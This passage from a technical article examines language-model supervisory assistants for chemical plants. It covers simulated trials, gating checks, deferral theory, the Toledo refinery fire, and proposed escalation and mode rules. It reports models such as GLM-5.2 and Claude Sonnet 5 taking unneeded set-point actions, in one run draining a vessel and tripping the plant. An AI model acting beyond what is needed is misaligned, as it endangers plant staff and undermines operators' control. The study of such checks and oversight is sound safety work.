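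### One decision, step by step

In one scenario, the ratio of two reactants in a feed changes two hours into the run. Under basic control, gas builds up in the recycle, and the reactor pressure climbs from about 2,705 kilopascals to the trip limit in roughly four hours.

A new alarm or a routine check every two hours prompts a decision. Ordinary software first writes the model a summary of the past four hours, with measurements, alarms, set points and earlier actions. The summary gives the time left before each variable moving towards a trip reaches its limit. At this scenario's average rate of about 74 kilopascals an hour, that time would be four hours when the pressure began to rise. The summary also includes a forecast of the next six hours if nobody acts, and a comparison of the effects earlier actions had with the effects they should have had.

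The model can then simulate the effects of possible actions up to 12 hours ahead. It must choose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It may change a set point, switch on the trims or overrides, start one of four prepared procedures (such as cutting production by 25 per cent), order a controlled shutdown, or do nothing, but it cannot move a valve directly.

A static check then tests the proposal against fixed rules, such as how far a set point may move in one step and how soon it may move again. If the proposal passes, the software copies the plant's exact state and runs two six-hour simulations, one with the action and one without. It rejects the action if acting would:

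- cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid;
- bring a trip forward by more than six minutes; or
- leave the pressure within 25 kilopascals of its limit, or the temperature within 3 °C, and at least one unit closer than doing nothing would.

If an action is rejected, the model gets the reasons and one more try. If the second try is also rejected, nothing changes. An accepted action takes effect three minutes later. In this scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 switched on the trims and, in later decisions, cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant kept running for the full 48 hours.

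### Why avoiding trips proved little

Alhazmi built 13 scenarios and ran each one three times with different measurement noise. In five no-action scenarios, basic control keeps the plant within its limits on its own, so the right decision is to do nothing. One of these has no disturbance, and the others include a cooling fault and random variation in the feed. In five safety scenarios, the plant trips on reactor pressure every time under basic control, but not under full conventional control. In three quality scenarios, the plant has to make a different grade of product, which basic control cannot do without the trims.

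The models were compared with basic control, full conventional control and a scripted supervisor. The scripted supervisor used nine fixed rules linking alarms to actions and had the same summary, permitted actions and checks as the models.

| Supervisor | Runs completed (of 39) | Unnecessary interventions (of 15) | Final diagnosis right (of 39) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
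| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

Only three of the 156 runs with a model ended in a trip, a large improvement on basic control, but full conventional control and the nine rules avoided every trip. The models' most useful actions included switching on conventional controls that had been switched off for the experiment.

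Their safety gains also came with lower production. In the safety scenarios, Sonnet 5 at high effort kept the peak pressure 23 kilopascals lower on average than full conventional control did, but fed the reactor about 19 per cent less material. Full conventional control is tuned for this plant and can run closer to the limit.

A further test of 64 scenarios, without language models, suggests that avoiding trips here takes little judgement. Alhazmi applied the same response to every scenario at the first opportunity. Switching on the overrides kept the plant running in every scenario across all five families of disturbance. Doing nothing also worked every time for cooling variation and feed variability, but only 9 per cent of the time when the feed composition changed.

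The models did much better than the alarm rules at diagnosis, but alarm rules are not designed to diagnose faults, so the comparison is a weak test. An ordinary statistical classifier, trained on 48 of the 64 scenarios, named the right fault in 52 per cent of tests on the other 16. That is within the range of the models' scores, although the scenarios differed. The models also needed time to reach the right diagnosis. Sonnet 5 at high effort was right in 10 of 39 runs at its first decision and in 26 at its last. In 22 runs it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it. An assistant that acted firmly on its first diagnosis would have acted on a wrong one about three-quarters of the time.

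### Acting when the plant needed nothing

The models had instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and every summary included an exact six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did. They still intervened in two-thirds of the no-action runs.

Any accepted action makes a run count as an unnecessary intervention, even if the model only switched on the trims, which full conventional control uses all the time. Conventional control scores zero because it has no supervisor to take an action. The 40 runs are therefore not equally bad, and 39 of them did not end in a trip. But the scripted supervisor was scored by the same strict rule and acted in only 4 of 15 runs. It did worse on the wider set of scenarios, where it intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no intervention, so language models are not the only supervisors with this problem.

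The number of chances to act may partly explain the needless interventions. Sonnet 5 at high effort made 12 decisions in every run. If the decisions were independent, a model that correctly held back 93 per cent of the time would still act needlessly at least once in about 60 per cent of runs, as Sonnet 5 did. To reduce this to one run in 20, it would have to hold back correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. Asking the model less often would also help, but it might then miss the start of a real upset.

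The summary may also have made a stable plant look as if it had a problem. It included a time-to-limit whenever a trend towards the limit was larger than its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the trend is. Random noise alone produces a trend that large, either towards or away from the limit, about a third of the time. Alhazmi did not test this explanation.

The summary's contents certainly affected the opposite mistake, failing to intervene when needed. The original summary listed the target and actual product grades but not the gap between them. In one quality scenario, Sonnet 5 did nothing in all three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the gap to the summary, the model switched on the trims every time and the error fell to 0.2 points. The number of unnecessary interventions did not change.

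### How needless actions emptied a vessel

One unnecessary intervention tripped the plant. A feed's composition was varying at random, which basic control can handle for the full 48 hours. Reactor pressure was still close to normal when GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and began to act.

Between 4.0 and 9.6 hours into the run, it took five actions. It switched on the overrides, cut production by a quarter, switched on the trims, and moved the reactor and pressure set points. Each action passed the checks, but together they set off a large, slow oscillation in the amount of liquid held downstream. The stripper drained and tripped on low level at 16.5 hours.

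Forward simulation missed the trip partly because the simulation of the last action ended at 15.6 hours, almost an hour too early. It also applied no safety margin to vessel levels, because those vessels are meant to fill and empty as buffers, so an action that left the stripper nearly empty after six hours would have passed. A new six-hour forecast started at about 10.5 hours or later would have reached the trip, so continued checking of the whole plant could in principle have caught it.

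The other two trips also involved the stripper. Sonnet 5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve when the feed had actually changed. It changed four level set points before switching on the trims, and the stripper overfilled at 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same disturbance and noise, it found the right cause and the plant kept running, though one pair of runs is not enough to show that more reasoning generally prevents trips. In the third trip, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a feed change, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that had not happened, and overfilled the stripper by acting on it.

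The paper is inconsistent about the checks in these three runs. It reports no rejections, but also reports that forward simulation vetoed two proposals in the run with the supposed sticking valve. In either case, the actions that went ahead had passed the checks.

Alhazmi also repeated Sonnet 5's high-effort runs without forward simulation, and then without any checks. The model completed all 39 runs both times. Forward simulation had rejected none of the model's 468 original decisions, so removing it made no difference. The checks rejected more from GLM-5.2, blocking 27 of its proposals, but it still tripped the plant twice.

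Alhazmi proposes remedies for these failures. The software should simulate sequences of actions and reject set-point changes that soon reverse earlier ones. A model should keep a verified diagnosis until new physical evidence contradicts it. If the measured levels and pressures drift from what earlier actions should have produced, control should pass from the model to an operator or to fixed logic that moves the plant to a safe holding point.

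### A gate based on need

Better simulation of harmful sequences would still let through actions that are harmless but unnecessary. In the experiment, the static check blocked actions that broke its fixed rules, and forward simulation blocked those that made things worse than doing nothing. Neither tested whether an action was needed. Alhazmi proposes adding a minimum-intervention gate, which would block any action if the plant is forecast to stay within its safety limits and production targets without it.

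The earlier tank, at 80 per cent full, has a time-to-limit of twelve minutes if the level rises at a constant rate. But if the level controller is already opening the outlet valve, a forward simulation might show the level peaking at 86 per cent and falling back. The gate would then block a harmless change of set point that kept to the fixed rules, even though the existing checks would allow it. If the simulation showed the level reaching the 92 per cent trip limit, the gate would let the proposal go on to the other checks.

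The gate relies on the forecast being accurate. If the outlet valve has stuck and the simulation does not include that fault, it will predict a recovery that does not happen, and the gate will block a necessary action. One safeguard is to compare an earlier forecast with what has happened since, as Alhazmi's summary already did with a forecast made an hour before. When the two disagree, the gate should stop treating the forecast as a reason to wait, and the operator should be told about the disagreement.

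Alhazmi tested a cautious version of the gate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios and measured autonomous coverage, the share of the run that the model managed without handing control to an operator.

| Forward simulation | Coverage without gate | Coverage with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the disturbance | 1.00 | 0.408 |
| Does not include it | 0.845 | 0.395 |

With the gate, an operator would have been in charge for about 28 hours of a 48-hour run. Blocking a needless action doesn't in itself reduce coverage, because the plant carries on and nobody has to take over. The gate must therefore have led to long periods of operator control, which is a heavy burden for someone already dealing with an alarm flood.

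The coverage figures measure the share of time the model was in charge, but not how many unnecessary interventions the gate prevented or how many handovers were justified. Alhazmi suggests judging such gates by plotting the risk while the model is in charge against its coverage. A plant could then choose a setting knowing both. It could also hand control to conventional automation instead of a person, which looks attractive here because there were no trips under full conventional control in the 13 main scenarios.

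A gate also blocks action only in situations it can detect. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that six versions of robot-control models still completed a task in 2.5 to 94.0 per cent of episodes when given an empty instruction. Blocking all movement when there is no instruction solves that, but it does not stop a robot given the meaningless instruction "xxx".

All of Alhazmi's results come from one simulated plant, with only one run of each model per scenario and noise pattern, so the statistical evidence is limited. The simulations were given the plant's exact state and the disturbance, whereas in a real plant both would have to be estimated from imperfect instruments. That advantage probably makes the models' record on trips look better than it would in a real plant. It also makes their unnecessary interventions harder to excuse, since they had a correct forecast.

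No operators took part in the test, so nobody knows whether they would have held back more often. The models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, which may show more restraint. That needs measuring, especially since Sonnet 5 made unnecessary interventions slightly more often at high effort than at low.

### Other agents that check before they act

Researchers have built several other agents that test an action before executing it. They have evaluated these agents mostly on faults that call for a response, so the results are little evidence of whether the agents can leave the process alone when they should.

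*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) comes closest to measuring when an AI should intervene. DeepSeek-V4-Flash set the target purities of a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and conventional controllers did the rest. When the column had to move to a new operating point, the agent's near-worst error was about a third of a standard advanced controller's working alone. When the column was already on target and a disturbance hit, the agent's error was about ten times the advanced controller's.

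Rosenthal also had the agent adjust the targets of simple control loops at the normal operating point. After every disturbance, the loops performed worse with the agent than when their targets were left alone. After a 20 per cent rise in feed, for instance, the typical error was 1.02 with the agent and 0.33 without it.

The agent often made the mistake of treating the plant's disturbed state as its new target. When the purity fell, it lowered the purity target to match, and the purity fell further. This happened in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point. A gate simulated each proposed change 30 minutes ahead, but the early changes were small enough to pass. When the gate did block a change, it restored the last accepted target, which had already drifted. The gate cut the near-worst error from 11.5 to 0.77 but did not bring the column back to its specification.

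One sentence added to the prompt, clarifying that the original target still applied, prevented the drift in all ten runs. Alhazmi's general instruction to hold back did not have that effect on the same model. Perhaps a prompt can correct a specific misunderstanding more easily than a general readiness to act.

Of the gate's 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the target purity was exactly at the gate's limit, so the slight overshoot of normal control counted as a violation. Setting the target slightly inside the limit should prevent most of these blocks. At one operating point where the ungated agent had behaved well, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs and ended them. Rosenthal included runs without a disturbance but did not count unnecessary interventions separately.

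Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking an agent's actions on their simulated acetone plant. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table shows the number of stops with two of the four models they tested. GPT-5 nano made decisions either every five minutes while a fault lasted or only when something new happened.

| Check before execution | GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | GPT-5 nano, on new events | Llama 3.2 3B, on new events |
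|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Forward simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| The same rules plus forward simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The agents clearly helped, but no single check was best in every case. A second opinion from the same model made matters worse in two of the three columns. Making fewer decisions seems to have helped GPT-5 nano when only the command's validity was checked, although the method of diagnosis changed at the same time. With forward simulation, GPT-5 nano took two to three minutes on average to make a decision. The experiment paused the plant's clock during each decision, but an operator with eight minutes to act would notice the delay.

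Every scenario contained a fault, so the study did not measure unnecessary interventions, but it did record harmful ones. In one run, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered the drum's level set point, which drew out more liquid. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. In another run, the agent kept the plant running past the point where it would have tripped unaided and past the end of the fault, but its repeated changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column. A drum ran empty and the plant tripped.

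Two smaller studies measured surplus actions within a response, which differs from responding when nothing is needed. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on a mixing unit and a stirred reactor, simulating every proposal before executing it. On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve it needed, but in runs with a weakened pump, 71 of the 184 pieces of equipment it switched on were surplus. The researchers also ran the system without faults, but only to confirm that it could operate the equipment normally.

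Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, counted wrong and missed actions on a similar mixing unit with a clogged pipe. GPT-4o's few errors were all omissions, so models do not always err by doing too much. However, the study included no scenario in which the right response was to do nothing. If the agent ran out of attempts without producing a valid action, the program executed the last invalid one anyway. The design called for a safety system to take over at that point, and a working plant would need one. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a related design, in which the software sends rejected plans and control actions back to the model for another try.

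Sending an action back for revision can push a model to find one that passes, when the best choice may be to take no action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid answers. The framework, which supplied the rules in the acetone experiment, scores the action separately from the diagnosis. A model that names the right fault can therefore still fail if it relies on a suspect reading, skips a step in the procedure or exceeds its authority, while one that cannot identify the fault can pass if it holds back and asks for a check.

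That gives credit for restraint, but the projection of consequences in the acetone experiment still checked whether an action would do harm, not whether it was needed. It rejected an action that would cross a safety limit or cut the safety margin much more than doing nothing would. A harmless but unnecessary change to a plant that was running normally could pass that part of the test.

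## When to defer and when to escalate

When an assistant defers, the problem passes to the operator, a written procedure or the automatic protection.

Operators can improvise, and they often know things that the plant data do not show, for instance that a technician is testing a sensor. But Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out that a wrong or late response from an operator can trigger an incident.

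A written procedure contains decisions that engineers made in advance, with time to think. To defer to one, the assistant should find it, confirm that the plant is in the state the procedure assumes, and show the operator the right step. If no procedure fits, the assistant should tell the operator, because the nearest match may be wrong.

Automatic protection acts quickly and needs no diagnosis. The assistant should never delay or reset a trip. But each trip covers only the hazard its designers had in mind. A relief valve that stops a column from bursting does not stop liquid from overflowing into the next vessel. The assistant therefore needs a list of what each trip guards against before it leaves a problem to the protection.

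### The cost of handing over

The classical rule for deferring comes from Chow (1970). A classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and it should answer only if it is at least 1 − c sure. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the classifier must be at least 80 per cent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability above this threshold does not matter, so 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. If a mistake is twenty times as bad as taking up a person's time, the agent should be at least 95 per cent sure before it acts.

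A fixed cost leaves out how often the person who receives the problem gets it wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, include the person's mistakes, so the model defers when its own expected error is higher than the expert's. They also allow for a charge for consulting the expert. For a plant, the rule becomes: defer if

(1 − a) × L > (1 − h) × L + d

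The assistant should defer if a is less than h − d ÷ L, where a is the chance that the assistant decides correctly, h is the chance that the person does, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and d is the loss from handing over, including from delay. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one.

Suppose the tank from the earlier example is filling, and the assistant has permission to reduce the feed slightly. A wrong decision loses 60 minutes of production. The table shows the expected loss in minutes, using invented figures.

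| Who decides | Calm shift | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.15 × 60 = 9 | 0.25 × 60 = 15 |
| Operator | 0.05 × 60 + 2 = 5 | 0.30 × 60 + 6 = 24 |
| Shift supervisor | 0.10 × 60 + 5 = 11 | 0.10 × 60 + 5 = 11 |

On a calm shift, the assistant should defer to the operator. During an alarm flood, the operator makes more mistakes and takes longer to get to the assistant's questions. The supervisor is then the best person to ask, despite knowing the unit less well, because the supervisor is not answering alarms.

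Under a rule that compared only the assistant with the operator, the assistant would have acted alone in the flood. That comparison would be a poor reason to widen its authority, because nobody has measured h for an operator facing an alarm every few seconds, and the assistant's own accuracy is also least certain then. A single false reading could mislead both the operator and the assistant.

The table also leaves out the effect on the operator's other work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model that can send questions to a queue of experts. Each question sent makes later ones wait longer, so the model should send one only if the expected loss from its own error is greater than the combined loss from the review and the extra waiting. When the backlog is longer, the model should answer alone at lower confidence. The analysis assumes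 that the experts are always right, but an overloaded operator can make mistakes.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead let the person's accuracy change, rising during a short warm-up and then falling with each case the person handles. On four image datasets, their workload-tracking method was generally more accurate than four existing methods, whatever share of the work the AI kept. The people were simulated, and they did not recover until the next session. An operator might recover within minutes of a flood ending, so a plant would need a measure of current load, such as the alarm rate and the number of unanswered messages, not just a count of the shift's decisions.

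### Toledo, 20 September 2022

A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, and caused about $597 million in damage. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), describes almost twelve hours of warnings and chances to shut down.

The trouble began the evening before, when water collected in a drum at the top of the crude distillation tower and spilled into the naphtha, a light flammable liquid. A new level instrument read 69 per cent when the water began to overflow, while the old one would have read 100, and nobody had told the operators. The water upset the units downstream, and shortly after 07:00 a relief valve there began opening and closing so violently that the pipework shook.

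At about 07:47 an operator outside warned over the radio that the pipe could not take much more, adding, "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP." A minute later, operators asked to bypass the shaking section. The refinery coordinator did not agree until 07:55, and by then a leak blocked the way to the bypass valve. At 08:12 a drain pipe broke off and released a large amount of naphtha, which did not ignite. Staff then carried out an emergency shutdown of the naphtha hydrotreater, which treats this liquid.

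That shutdown left naphtha from the crude tower with only one outlet, a storage line that was too small for the flow during an upset. The tower exceeded its normal pressure at least 11 times during the day shift, opening relief valves each time. Between 15:00 and 16:00, managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation, which means stopping the feed and recirculating the oil already inside. They decided against both. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the night shift did not learn that these options existed.

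Soon after the night shift took over, an operator cut all the light crude from the tower's feed, which caused another upset. The overhead drum filled to 89 per cent. At 17:41 an operator opened a valve to send the excess to a gas plant that was supposedly out of use. A column there overflowed through an open bypass into the fuel gas drum, which normally holds gas for the refinery's furnaces.

The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 18:10. The console operator received 55 alarms in the six or seven minutes before radioing for someone to check it. Field operators began draining the drum, but naphtha was entering about twice as fast as the closed drain to the flare could remove it. Two of them, who were brothers, eventually released naphtha onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 18:46. A console operator did not realise where the liquid was coming from and close the valve until 19:04.

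The console had recorded 3,712 alarms in twelve hours. The CSB lists both the alarm flood and the failure to shut down or circulate among the contributing causes. The night coordinator ordered a refinery shutdown after liquid had reached the furnaces, but by then it was too late, as it had been at Milford Haven.

An assistant might have helped most at 17:41, by showing that the gas plant's bypass was open and its liquid outlet shut. At 18:10 it could have named the open valve as the likely source, so the operators would have known to stop the flow before draining the drum. One console operator later described the evening's events as a "normal upset". It is less clear that an assistant would have changed the decision made at the afternoon meeting, because the people there knew the tower was unstable and had considered shutting it down.

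A limit agreed in advance might have changed the decision. After the accident, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that states when to shut the tower down or circulate. CSB found that this procedure would have required one or the other before noon on the day of the accident.

### An escalation ladder

The ladder below lists proposed triggers, based on these lessons, that an assistant could apply. Nobody has tested this set on operators.

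| Step | Trigger | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | There is still time for the operator to act | Probable fault, a check and one action |
| Shift supervisor | No response by a deadline, time-to-limit shorter than the response time, a long alarm flood, or the assistant has lost track of the plant | The open decision and its deadline |
| Field operator | Instruments contradict each other and somebody can safely look | What to look at, and known hazards nearby |
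| Recommended shutdown | The plant meets a written shutdown condition, or nobody can correct the fault in time and no trip covers it | The condition and the shutdown procedure |
| Emergency response | Signs of fire or a release, or people in danger | The location and the reading |

The deadlines follow from the time-to-limit. In the tank example, a message to an operator in a flood has to appear by 83 per cent, so the assistant sends it at 82. Suppose the supervisor needs a minute to reach the console and two to check and act. The tank then takes four minutes to respond, so the supervisor has to be told by 85 per cent, seven minutes before the trip. If the operator has not responded at 84 per cent, the assistant should contact the supervisor. From 88 per cent, the assistant can only warn that the trip is coming.

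Since operators may acknowledge alarms unread, "no response" should mean no sign of action, such as opening the tank's display or moving a valve.

A long alarm flood is a reason to involve the supervisor even if no single fault looks serious. At Toledo, only two ten-minute periods between 07:00 and 19:00 fell below the flood threshold. According to the CSB, the refinery now tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes and reviews each case. Tracking this count live could alert a supervisor in time to send a second person to the console.

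The field operator's step needs the most care because it puts somebody next to the equipment. The Toledo fuel gas drum had two level instruments. One was calibrated for a heavier liquid, so it read too low when the drum held naphtha. It also fell to zero when the men opened a drain beside it, which made the drum appear to be emptying. The difference between the two readings was a clue that the drum contained naphtha, and the refinery has since added an alarm for that difference. CSB suggests that console operators compare the two readings and find the source of the liquid before they ask anyone to check the drum. An assistant could make that comparison in a second. It should send any request for a field check through the console operator or supervisor, who may know of other people or hazards in the area.

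Some signs justify skipping steps. At 18:39, seven minutes before the vapour ignited, a gas detector near the drum read 100 per cent of the concentration at which vapour can ignite. A configuration error had disabled the detector's alarm in the control room, but the reading still appeared on the console. Software monitoring that reading could have called for an evacuation without identifying the source of the gas.

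If an assistant's forecasts stop matching the measurements, its diagnosis keeps changing or important data stop arriving, it no longer has a reliable picture of the plant. It should then withdraw its earlier advice and list what it can still confirm. Asking operators to take over without this information would add to their work at a bad moment, and in Alhazmi's small trial of a cautious gate, operators would have been in charge for more than half the run.

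The assistant also has to state in the message who is now responsible for the decision. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 nuclear plant operators for *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* and found that unclear responsibilities added to their stress, as did alarms and emergency work. If the assistant alerts the supervisor, the operator should be able to see that it has. Otherwise, each may assume the other is handling the problem.

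### When the operator ignores or rejects a warning

Repeating an unanswered warning can make people less likely to listen. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible reasons why clinicians override computer alerts. They may have too much to process, or repetition of the same alert may have dulled their response. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert. If that decline compounded, they would accept a fourth alert only about a third as often as the first. Plant operators may behave differently, but there is little reason to expect them to tolerate repeated alerts better.

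A sensible limit is therefore one message and one reminder, with the reminder timed for the last moment when the operator could still act. After that, the assistant should alert someone else. If new facts, such as a second instrument confirming the fault, justify raising the matter again, the message should begin with them.

The assistant learns more from a rejection than from silence, because a rejection shows that the operator has seen the message. The operator may know that the outlet valve is fine and the level sensor is faulty. The operator should be able to give a reason with one touch, such as "already handling it" or "reading is wrong", which the assistant can then check against the data. If the data contradict the reason, the assistant can show the conflicting reading once. Otherwise, it should drop the matter.

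If the assistant went to the supervisor every time an operator rejected its advice, operators would see it as an informer and soon learn to press "already handling it" to keep it quiet. It seems better for the assistant to contact the supervisor only when the plant reaches a limit agreed in advance, and to tell the operator at the same time. The supervisor should see the operator's reason next to the assistant's.

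Research on human crews helps with how to word a concern, though most of it comes from hospitals. *Investigating voice in action teams* reviews 26 studies of people speaking up, 22 of them in healthcare, two in aviation and two in the military. In a simulation reported in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, staff with little authority were reluctant to challenge a leader who was making poor decisions. They said they hinted or kept quiet mainly because the patient was awake and could hear them.

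*Facing hierarchy* put eight trainee obstetricians in a simulation where their supervisor made a mistake that endangered mother and baby. Their strategies included reporting only the clinical facts and framing the facts to try to sway the supervisor. An assistant that displays "tower pressure 39" is also reporting only the facts, and the operator has to work out the objection. If there is time, that may be enough, or a question such as "Is tank 5 still filling?" may work better. When time is short, the message should state the disagreement and the deadline: "Feed still on. Recommend circulation by 15:30."

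The second strategy is risky for a language model because it can easily write a persuasive case from selected evidence. A message that disputes an operator's decision should therefore include the reading that most strongly contradicts the assistant's view, if there is one.

An assistant won't stay quiet to protect a career, but people can dismiss it without social consequences. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that research has concentrated on making juniors braver about speaking up and neglected how leaders encourage or discourage them. The events at Toledo support this argument. The operator at the shaking pipe was blunt and the request for the bypass was specific, but approval still took seven minutes. A plant that installs an assistant should decide beforehand who must answer its escalations and how quickly.

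### Should an assistant be able to start a shutdown?

The case for letting the assistant shut down the unit is that people often do so too late. They want to protect production, they have spent hours trying to save the unit, and they see each new setback as one more thing to fix. Many plants give every worker the authority to stop unsafe work, and Toledo had such a policy, but the CSB calls this a last resort because one person has to oppose a group in the middle of a crisis. Software would not face that pressure, and it could act while the operators were busy with alarms.

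The main objection to letting an assistant shut down a plant is that shutdowns are themselves dangerous. At Toledo, the emergency shutdown of one unit destabilised the next one for the rest of the day. Needless shutdowns would also be common unless the assistant was extremely accurate, because few upsets need a shutdown. Suppose a plant has 200 upsets a year, and in one of them a shutdown is necessary but nobody orders it. An assistant that catches 90 per cent of such cases and wrongly shuts down in 2 per cent of the others would cause about four needless shutdowns a year and 0.9 useful ones.

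On those invented figures, the assistant would still be worth having if an accident cost more than about 4.4 times as much as a needless shutdown, which a major fire easily does. False alarms alone therefore don't rule it out, but the calculation omits some of their effects. Each needless shutdown and restart brings another chance of an accident, and after the second or third, the staff would probably find a way to disconnect the assistant. Operators might also wait for it to act when they would once have shut the plant down themselves.

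Independent trips are a stronger argument against giving an assistant this authority. If engineers can write the shutdown condition as a measurement crossing a limit, they can build a trip with its own sensor and valve and test it regularly. A language model that reads the same instruments as the operators has the same gaps in its information, and nobody can test it against every upset. For example, CSB found that a simple interlock that closed the naphtha valve when the column's level was high would have automatically stopped the overflow at Toledo. The design team may have deleted such an interlock from the plans in 2016. The safety systems on the furnaces could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes.

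An assistant could help detect slow deterioration that automatic trips miss because no single limit captures it, such as a tower whose relief valves keep opening while its drum overfills and the operators fall behind. But there is usually time for the assistant to recommend a shutdown and for a person to decide. It should send the recommendation to someone with the authority to order the shutdown and include a deadline for an answer.

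If nobody answers, a plant could let conventional logic move the unit to a holding state that engineers have chosen in advance, such as reduced feed or circulation. The assistant would start a countdown to the move, which anyone at the console could cancel, but it would not choose the valves or their order. A false alarm would then usually reduce production rather than force a full restart. Engineers would still have to show that the holding state was safe to enter from whatever condition the plant was in. At Toledo, for example, the gas plant was supposedly bypassed but still had an open path to the furnaces.

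## Writing the rules of conduct for an upset

How an assistant should behave changes several times during a single upset. A forty-word message about a stuck valve may help the operator at 09:00 and get in the way at 09:20. A plant therefore has to define the stages of an upset, limit what the assistant may do in each, and decide how to enforce those limits.

Alarm systems offer a model for these rules. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2010), a supplier's paper on the first edition of ISA-18.2, describes a grid called a state matrix. When a distillation column crashes, logic in the controller identifies the column's state, and the matrix determines which alarms the operator sees. The table below proposes the same approach for an assistant, but nobody has tested it on operators.

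| Mode | Unprompted messages | Length | Assistant's own actions | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Anything that gives the operator something to do; tips and reminders wait for a pause | Up to 60 words | Small set-point changes within fixed limits, if the plant needs them | Operator |
| Early upset | Suspected faults and checks; no tips or reminders | Up to 40 words | Only with the operator's approval each time | Supervisor, if the operator misses a deadline |
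| Flood | Only what could prevent a trip, damage or injury; at most two in ten minutes | First line up to 15 words | None | Supervisor, if the operator has too little time or the flood lasts ten minutes |
| Shutdown | Only a shutdown step that has failed | First line up to 15 words | None | Supervisor |
| Recovery | Unexplained faults, the next procedure step, and held messages that still apply | Up to 40 words | None until the supervisor restores them | Supervisor, before a restart with a fault unexplained |

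In every mode, the assistant may answer an operator's question, warn of danger to people and call for an emergency response.

The limit of two messages in ten minutes matches Hollifield's estimate of the most alarms an operator can handle over long periods. In shutdown mode the automatic sequence carries out the shutdown, so the assistant has little to add unless, for example, a valve that should have closed is still open. In recovery mode the assistant is not allowed to change settings, because levels may be far from normal and some controllers may still be in manual, which makes its forecasts less reliable. The restart rule in the last row would have applied at Milford Haven, where operators restarted the compressor while the debutaniser problem was still unexplained.

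Limits on the assistant's actions should follow the mode of each unit, because a single mode for the whole site would not work when units are in different states. At Toledo, the naphtha hydrotreater was shut down while the crude tower kept running in an upset for the rest of the day. Limits on messages should follow the busiest unit on the console, because one operator has to read them all.

### Detecting the mode

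The alarm rate is the simplest signal. With the IChemE Safety Centre's thresholds, flood mode would start above ten alarms in ten minutes and end below five. Suppose the ten-minute count, checked once a minute, runs 8, 11, 9, 12, 9, 6, 4. With a single threshold of ten, the assistant would enter and leave flood mode twice, and could release held messages each time it left, while the console was still busy. With the lower exit threshold, it would enter once, at 11, and leave once, at 4.

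An alarm's deadband works the same way. The starting values in ISA-18.2, as Siemens reproduces them, are 5 per cent of the measuring range for level and 2 per cent for pressure.

A ten-minute count also responds quickly to the start of a flood and slowly to its end. At the Milford Haven rate, split evenly between two consoles, the eleventh alarm would arrive 48 seconds after the first. If the alarms then stopped, the count would take almost ten minutes to fall below five. This bias is reasonable because operators still have a backlog after the alarms stop. But a single chattering alarm could start flood mode in a healthy plant, so the counter should ignore rapid repeats.

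A trip signal is a clearer sign that a unit has entered shutdown mode, provided engineers have listed which trips count. A tripped spare pump, for example, should not count. Slaugenhaupt, in *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number?*, warns that similar logic for hiding alarms during an upset needs the right sensors to detect each condition, and can be more complex than a safety function because it may affect hundreds of alarms. This complexity is a good reason to have only five modes with a few limits each.

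Operators may know things that no signal shows, such as that a planned start-up is about to set off fifty expected alarms. A switch on the console would let them choose a quieter mode in advance. The setting should expire after a fixed time, as shelving does, so that it doesn't stay on if everyone forgets about it. The switch cannot be the only way to enter this mode, because an operator overwhelmed by alarms is unlikely to think of pressing it.

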